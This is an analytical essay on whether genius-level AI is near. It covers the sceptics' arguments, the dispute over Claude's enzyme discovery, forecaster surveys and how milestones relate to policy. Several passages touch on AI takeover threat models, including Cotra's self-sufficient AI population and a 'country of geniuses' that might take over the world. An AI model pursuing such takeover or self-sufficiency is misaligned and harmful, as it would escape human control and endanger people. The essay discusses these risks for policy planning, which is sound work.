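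Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the combined revenue.

### How good is the agents' research?

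All these measures would be misleading if agents produced a lot of research of little value. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But someone had already done the hardest part of the work, which was choosing the question and designing the experiments.

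Results on other research tasks are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still fail most complex debugging problems. One study found that experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out.

Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025. If that continues, people will have less to contribute by choosing what the agents do next. But a good decision in the middle of a project is easier to recognise than a question worth years of work, and Anthropic's comparison provides little evidence about whether Claude could find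 such a question.

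## Why do some doubt that genius-level AI is coming?

Some sceptics think AI companies have chosen the wrong method altogether. Others doubt that today's AI will gain several abilities it lacks, such as learning on the job or finding a question worth years of work. Still others doubt that "smarter than a genius" describes anything useful. These objections differ a lot in the delay they imply before a country of geniuses arrives, and in whether they imply that AI would also be held back afterwards.

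### The wrong method

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He said on a 2025 podcast that scaling them up would never produce human-level AI because, as Fortune (2025) summarised it, they predict text without understanding the world. He also specifically dismissed the idea of a "country of geniuses", and expected instead systems with enormous memories that could answer almost any ordinary question but couldn't invent solutions to new problems.

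In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he crudely dismissed the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path".

One of his arguments is about quantities of data, and Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives the numbers. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte a second:

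16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes.

A small child has already seen about as much data as a large language model is trained on, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough to reach human-level AI.

The byte counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A child's view barely changes from one second to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant. Children born blind receive none of them and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun has a stronger argument that text leaves out much of how objects behave, but companies can train models on video too.

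LeCun has also argued in lectures that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a probability *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and almost zero for 10,000. This calculation holds only if a model can't notice a mistake and go back. Models now routinely correct their own mistakes, and their long mathematical proofs would be nearly impossible otherwise.

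Those proofs are the best evidence against LeCun's 2025 forecast. If most of them are correct, AI has invented solutions to new problems. LeCun could reply that today's models are no longer the pure text predictors he meant, because they also learn by trial and reward and use other programs to check their work. His claim about scaling could then still be true, but it would apply only to a method that companies have already moved beyond.

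His doubts about the physical world have held up better. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" with signals such as video from industrial sensors. He says this is why there are no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. However, Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't require good control of a body, so an AI that outdid every Nobel Prize winner at work on a computer could meet it even if it couldn't clear a table.

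LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is impossible. AMI Labs, the company he co-founded after leaving Meta, has raised over $1 billion to build "world models", which predict what will happen after an action and can therefore compare plans before trying them. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* he looks forward to assistants that would be like "a staff of really smart people". (He has a commercial interest in being right about language models, as do the companies he criticises.)

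Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, makes a related argument from neuroscience in *Large Language Mistake*, a 2025 essay in The Verge. He criticizes Amodei and other AI executives for treating language as if it were thought. Some people who lose language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess, so the brain can think without language. This is good evidence about brains, but it doesn't show that a machine can't learn to reason from text, because, as Yudkowsky argued, predicting text can be harder than writing it.

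### Answers without questions

The 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* replies directly to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century. Its author, Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, expects current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

Wolf had always been a top student, good at guessing what his examiners would ask. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent things that weren't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He concluded that a genius isn't a good student scaled up. Copernicus had to reject nearly everything in what Wolf calls his "training dataset" to propose that the Earth goes round the Sun.

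Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two big discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, and both cite CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes the 25 years between its discovery and its use in gene editing as a sign that more ingenuity would have got there sooner. Wolf thinks AI lacks this particular kind of ingenuity. The example doesn't perfectly suit either argument, because most of those 25 years went on finding out what CRISPR did. Biologists noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the proposal to edit genes followed in 2012.

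According to Fortune (2025), Wolf argued a few months later that language models predict the most likely answer, while a discovery is usually the most interesting one. The chess models described earlier outplayed the players they learned from by choosing the most popular move. But a model that chose the most popular view in the astronomy of 1540 would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

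But unlikely answers are easy to produce. A model can list a hundred heresies in a minute, and at least ninety-nine will be wrong. Copernicus, unlike a crank, had a good sense of which heresy deserved years of work, so models may lack judgement more than boldness. Training can also reward things other than agreement. For example, a program can check whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether the proof flatters anyone.

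AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't refute Wolf, because he predicted something like them. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, but he said in advance that this wouldn't count as Einstein-level. So far, AI has been better at finding proofs than at making them elegant. For him, an Einstein-level result in mathematics would connect two unrelated fields and open a new area of research, just as inventing Go would be a greater achievement than playing it brilliantly.

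He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that isn't in its training data, to see whether it starts generating the right questions. He admitted that this is difficult because companies train models on nearly everything people have written.

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed something close to what Wolf had asked for. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, it announced that Claude had found a new biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

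In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had copies of Claude search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, and narrowed 3,500 candidates to the 20 most promising.

According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the agents' instructions were to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes and didn't mention repeated DNA. One agent read a stretch of virus DNA as plain letters and noticed a short sequence repeating at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the human scientists.

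The agent noticed something that nobody had asked about, whereas ordinary DNA-search software finds only the features users specify. This is some evidence against Wolf, who wanted AI that could make proposals from tiny hints.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times report, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told the newspaper that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers about the enzymes.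 Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. Information about it might have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's biologists contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The paper's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and one outside biologist counts four senior molecular biologists among its six authors.

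Anthropic ran the search ten more times, and none of the new runs found the repeats, according to Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026). If Claude had been remembering the system from Mestre's drafts, at least one of the ten would probably have found it again. The failures are therefore slight evidence against a leak, but they also mean that the original find was partly luck.

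Other researchers had also been close. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* had described an enzyme of this kind in a giant virus, with an unexplained stretch of DNA beside it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

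Even if Claude did all of this without help, it found only a strange pattern with an unknown purpose, as CRISPR was in 1987. The similarity to CRISPR may be limited, because the gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told Scripps News that choosing what was interesting in the data is "a real shift" for AI, but that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

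The discovery is better evidence that many copies of an AI can work quickly than that any of them is a genius. If Mestre is right, a doctoral researcher with the same data had already seen the pattern. The agents did in a day what Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but people still had to do every laboratory experiment. The discovery doesn't refute Wolf's main claim, because it didn't overturn an accepted idea.

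### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the AI team for Tesla's self-driving cars, has more practical doubts. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said AGI was still about a decade away. He said AI agents couldn't use computers well enough and couldn't be relied on to remember something after being told once.

A new employee may be slower than an AI on her first morning, but after six months she knows which measurements her colleagues don't trust, whom to ask, and what the team tried last year. A model that starts each conversation with the same knowledge has to get all this from notes, which is a large disadvantage on a project lasting months. However, Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that learning on the job might turn out not to be a barrier, because models can read so much background material at once.

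Karpathy also thinks people mistake a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. In his experience at Tesla, going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as getting to 90%, and each further nine took as much again. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every step has to go right:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

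The last two rows would look almost the same in a short demonstration.

Running many copies can make up for poor reliability in work that needs to succeed only once, such as a search, provided someone can recognise the success. It doesn't help a self-driving car, which has to succeed on every trip. Suppose each run of the enzyme search had a 5% chance of finding the repeats. Ten runs would all fail 60% of the time, but 59 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Those 59 runs would use about 12 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI can generate in a day on the estimate given earlier.

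Science includes both kinds of work, so Karpathy's doubt applies to some of it much more than the rest. The evidence from 2026 is mixed in the same way. Most of OpenAI's successful longer agent tasks still needed a person to step in. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both results. But coding improved faster than Karpathy seems to have expected. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his own code to leaving about 80% of it to agents.

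Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do poorly when a problem differs from their training examples. In one early experiment he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. It failed on odd numbers because it had never seen a final digit of 1. A child who understood "copy what you see" would have copied them easily. Marcus thinks AI needs explicit rules and symbols alongside neural networks.

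Marcus was still sceptical in September 2026, when the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. AI's results on open mathematical problems are hard to reconcile with a strong version of his argument, since no one could have trained a model on proofs that didn't exist. But many of those results use Lean, a system of explicit rules and symbols. Marcus can fairly say that a neural network working with a proof checker is closer to what he recommended than to what he criticised.

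### Is intelligence the right thing to measure?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the idea of genius-level AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should ask about AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than worry about its intelligence. Humans today have much the same brains as humans ten thousand years ago but can do vastly more because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI rather than with unaided people.

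They still consider AI important, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it, whereas Amodei expects enormous changes in five to ten years.

They also doubt that AI has much room to surpass people at many important tasks. Computers far surpassed humans at chess because even the best players left a lot of room for improvement. In other tasks, chance sets a limit that the best humans may have nearly reached. If the favourite in an election has a 60% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who picks the favourite will be wrong in 40% of such contests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

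This prediction is unusually clear for a debate about concepts, but the half about persuasion now looks doubtful. They chose persuasion as an example of a field where human performance is near its limit, yet one AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. The result doesn't quite refute them, since people may be glad to have given money to a good cause.

Their comparison with people who have AI tools also depends on people continuing to add something. For some years, a strong chess player working with a program could beat the program alone. Then the programs improved so much that human advice was rarely worth taking. If the same happened in science, a scientist with AI would do no better than the AI alone, and it would again make sense to ask how good the AI was.

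Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about the economy, where people often take years to adopt better tools. They give less reason to doubt that AI could surpass the best human scientists in fields such as mathematics, where nothing suggests that human ability is close to the limit.

### Later, or never?

Most of these sceptics say that genius-level AI needs something companies don't yet have, but none claims that it is impossible. Their doubts have different implications for how long it would take to get what's missing and whether AI would also stall above genius level.

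| Doubt | Prospects for genius level | Would it also hold AI back above that level? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are the wrong method | Needs a different kind of system | Yes, until someone builds one |
| AI answers but doesn't question | Needs training that rewards challenging accepted ideas | Yes, where progress needs new questions |
| AI can't learn on the job or work reliably | About ten years away, as of 2025 | Probably not |
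| Neural networks fail on unfamiliar problems | Needs explicit rules and symbols as well | Yes, for neural networks alone |
| Intelligence is the wrong thing to measure | Poorly defined, and less important than adoption | Only where humans are already near the limit |

LeCun says his objection covers both levels. *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* (Kim, 2025) summarises an interview in which he says the usual approach of bigger models, more synthetic data and more human graders is "never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. If he is right, AI's ability might level off until someone finds another method.

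Even if Karpathy was right about what was missing in 2025, millions of AI systems working as researchers might supply it in much less than the decade he expected. They wouldn't have to be geniuses in every field to test new designs for memory, for example, and learning on the job looks like an engineering problem that many fast workers could solve.

Wolf's doubt is harder to answer this way. If AI research needs a new idea as unlikely as Copernicus's, and AI is bad at having such ideas, then a million copies would mostly improve the existing method. Much therefore depends on whether the next advances in AI need such an idea or just a lot of good engineers. The progress of the past two years came largely from better training and more computing power, which suggests that engineering may be enough, but it can't show what the next stage will need.

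### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

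These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Treating the experts' medians as the view of one person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

On that view, AGI is still somewhat more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never.

The definition also has an unusual requirement, that AI outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The 90th percentile is well below a Nobel Prize winner, but a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. Even if this kind of AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, AI could reach genius level in several sciences much earlier.

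The experts may also be too cautious. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a good reason to move the dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and most of the sceptics' doubts are about other kinds of work.

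## How useful is genius level as a milestone?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match the best professionals. Even a correct date would be useful only to people with some idea of what would happen afterward.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". If it arrived in 2028, the century of progress in biology that he expects in that period would be complete between 2033 and 2038, and people could plan around that. For example, a student starting medical school in 2028 might reconsider oncology, because most cancer would disappear at about the time she finished her specialist training.

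If AI improves quickly after reaching genius level, it will stay at that level only briefly. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months after an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. A government that started planning when AI reached genius level might still be hiring staff when superintelligence arrived. Governments would do better to watch for the automation of AI research, which could come before AI reaches genius level in most other fields. Zvi calls Amodei's definition of powerful AI a fine alternative to "AGI", but he thinks asking what genius-level AIs would do over several years in a "steady state" is mostly the wrong question, because by then we would have passed the point of no return.

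Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such threshold matters much. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and soon helped to end a war. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor quickly followed by large effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

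They also criticise Amodei's definition for combining what an AI can do, such as prove theorems, with what people allow it to do, such as order materials and direct experiments. A hospital could have an AI that outperformed every medical researcher and still not let it experiment on patients.

This is a good objection to using the date to predict economic change, but it works less well for AI research, because AI companies already let their agents write code and run experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and want early warning of it, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't provide any. AI could meet such a definition while still being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

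### Three forecasts with the same date

Suppose a government asks Ana, Ben and Carla for advice. All three expect powerful AI in 2028. Ana expects superintelligence within a year of that, Ben expects it after ten years, and Carla thinks it will never arrive.

| | Ana: within a year | Ben: after ten years | Carla: never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | By 2028, develop tests that would still work on much smarter systems | Test each generation, and have the geniuses help to design the next tests | Test genius-level systems very thoroughly, because people will use them for decades |
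| Drug-trial capacity | Low priority | Start expanding it now | Start expanding it now, and keep going |
| International agreements | Have limits on superintelligence in force before 2028 | Start with inspections, and agree on limits by the mid-2030s | Agree on weapons and cyberattacks, and don't bother with superintelligence |

They do all want good tests for genius-level AI by 2028, because even a country of geniuses that never got any smarter might be able to take over the world. But Ana wouldn't be very reassured if the 2028 model passed. She would worry more about the models it helped to build, so she would want the company to test each model before using it for AI research, not only before selling it.

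If the government built a network of trial hospitals from 2028 to 2031, Ben would expect seven years of use from it before superintelligence arrived. Carla would expect it to be useful indefinitely. Ana would expect superintelligence to arrive two years before the hospitals opened, and would rather spend the money on preventing a disaster.

Ana's advice on hospitals also depends on how much she thinks a superintelligence could do. If she agreed with Amodei that drugs would still need slow trials, she might want the hospitals as much as Ben does, provided she thought humans would remain in control. So the government needs to ask her both how soon AI will pass genius level and how much difference that will make to medicine.

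A gap of one year causes the most trouble for international agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force twenty months later, in March 1970, and that doesn't include the time spent negotiating it. If Ana is right about the one-year gap, a government that waited for powerful AI before starting talks would almost certainly be too late.

Some people already give advice like Ana's. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay from July in which Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check what they were doing.

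In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Carla would think the ban harmless and pointless. She would care much more about his other demand, a pause on advanced AI development, because a pause could delay genius-level AI.

If all three learned that powerful AI would arrive in 2031 instead, they could delay most of their plans by three years. But if Ana came to agree with Carla that superintelligence would never arrive, she would have to rewrite most of her advice. Their recommendations therefore depend more on the gap between genius level and superintelligence than on a few years' error in the arrival date of powerful AI.

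A government that found all three views equally plausible could begin negotiations now, because they can't wait if Ana is right, and also build the hospitals, because they would be valuable if Ben or Carla is right. Forethought takes a similar approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, asking which preparations can wait and which can't.

### When there is no single date

Ana, Ben and Carla could also find that they had never agreed about 2028, because the date depends on which fields each of them counts. Suppose AI passes the best mathematicians in 2026, the best programmers in 2027, the best chemists in 2030 and the best experimental biologists in 2034. Amodei's definition requires AI to be better in "most relevant fields", which here means three of the four, so powerful AI arrives in 2030. Now suppose history and literature also count, and AI passes the best humans in history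 in 2033 and in literature in 2036. "Most" then means four fields out of six, so powerful AI arrives in 2033, three years later, even though the AI is the same.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the differences between definitions of "AGI" hardly mattered when AI was far from meeting any of them. But AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven, so it may meet some definitions years before others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

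AI might also never go through a stage that anyone would call genius level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI must go from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which far exceed humans at some things and fall far short at others. For example, a system could be centuries ahead of us in mathematics but bad at running a laboratory.

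Toner recommends naming the specific development that would change things and explaining why. For an intelligence explosion, this could be the full automation of AI research. For mass unemployment, it could be AI that adapts to new work as well as people do. Similarly, a forecast of when AI will reach genius level in mathematics is of little use to someone planning drug trials, who needs a forecast for biology.

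Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, agrees that different purposes need different milestones. She studies whether AI could take over the world, so in January 2026 she proposed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. These AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz and build chips. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

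Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, is much harder to misunderstand than "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". It also relates directly to the danger she has in mind, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon shut down too. But it would work poorly as a warning, because Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. She warns against waiting for a self-sufficient population before putting controls in place.

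### Picturing a country of people

The strongest argument for Amodei's comparison is that people can reason about it. He says there is "some concreteness" to asking what humans could do unaided in the next hundred years, because we can look at what they did in the last hundred. For example, average life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he thinks another doubling in a compressed century would fit the trend.

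Readers can also use the comparison to check his predictions. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. After a hundred years at that rate,

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so 13% of today's death rate would remain. Amodei thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, but at 2% a year that would take about 150 years. His prediction is therefore more optimistic than his own trend. It would be very hard to find such a discrepancy in a forecast that just said AI would "transform medicine".

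The comparison also helps people who don't follow AI see why it matters. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses has just appeared. Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, calls this a useful metaphor and notes that 50 million is slightly more than the population of Spain. Hagens, who mostly writes about energy and says he is no AI expert, is the kind of reader the metaphor is for.

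But the population of Spain will be about as clever next year as it is now. Anyone who pictures 50 million Spaniards will naturally ask what they would do over the next ten years, and may forget that the AI systems could build something much cleverer in the first year. Amodei's January essay discusses self-improvement, but people are more likely to remember the picture, which leaves it out.

Humans are also more alike than AIs need to be. Amodei admits that his analogy "is not perfect", because the geniuses could range from completely obedient to very alien in what they want. Zvi adds that healthy humans all reach roughly similar limits, whereas a company can give an AI many times more hardware. Hagens objects that a country also needs energy, water and materials, which Amodei's essay hardly mentions. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) argues more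 broadly that much of the language people use about AI is anthropomorphic and misleading.

One commenter on Amodei's 2024 essay suspected that he deliberately described the five to ten years after AGI as if AI development had stopped, so that politicians would take a radical future more seriously. If so, the simplification may have been worthwhile in 2024, when many politicians had never thought about such AI. It is harder to justify in policy advice for years when smarter systems may arrive.

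The phrase now appears in policy documents. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic presents on its website as a set of policy proposals, uses it for what legislators may soon face and describes them as slow. An analysis from Fudan University repeats the phrase when summarising Amodei's argument, then examines how Anthropic's commercial interests affect its proposals.

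The phrase works well as a warning to legislators, because they would need to act before the geniuses arrive whether Ana, Ben or Carla is right. It is much less useful for deciding what a law should limit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, warns instead that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Legislators can start drafting a law against such repression without first deciding how AI compares with a Nobel Prize winner.

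"A century of human progress in a decade" is a more useful description than "a country of geniuses" because it describes how much gets done and doesn't require the researchers to stay equally clever throughout. If smarter systems arrived in the third year, the century of progress might take six years instead of ten. The description would still mislead people who expected every field to speed up equally, since AI might do several centuries of mathematics while medicine advanced by thirty years.

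### What to publish with the date

A forecaster who gives a date for genius level could also say how soon superintelligence is likely to follow, ideally by giving the chance that it arrives within one year, within ten years and so on. A single number can leave out too much. If Ana, Ben and Carla are equally likely to be right, the median gap is ten years, but there is a one-in-three chance that the gap is a year or less. There is no meaningful average, because Carla's gap is infinite. Nobody can check these estimates until AI has reached genius level, when it may be too late to use them.

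Companies can now measure the share of AI research that AI does, but the percentage can be misleading. Suppose AI did part of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest. Doing the first 26% of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast, while going from 90% to 99% would raise the speed from ten times the original to a hundred times.

Real AI systems also help with work they don't lead. METR estimates that Anthropic's research pace had roughly doubled by October, although Claude was leading only about a quarter of the work in August. A forecast of the share of research that AI leads should therefore also include how much faster the research is going.

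Generation times may be the most useful addition, because companies can take them from their own records and outsiders can audit them. The year Ana expects between genius level and superintelligence is long enough for four rounds if each takes three months, but only one if each takes nine. So if companies reported in 2027 that a round still took nine months, Ana would have to explain how rounds were about to get much faster, or how a single new model could go from genius level to superintelligence.

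Companies would have to measure the time from the day one model starts helping with research to the day its successor does. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies also use models they haven't released. Companies would also need to report how much better each model was than the last, since four small improvements in a year might add up to less than one large one.

Governments could change the generation time as well as measure it. If they adopted Amodei's proposed waiting period, Ana might have to move her date for superintelligence even if she still expected powerful AI in 2028.
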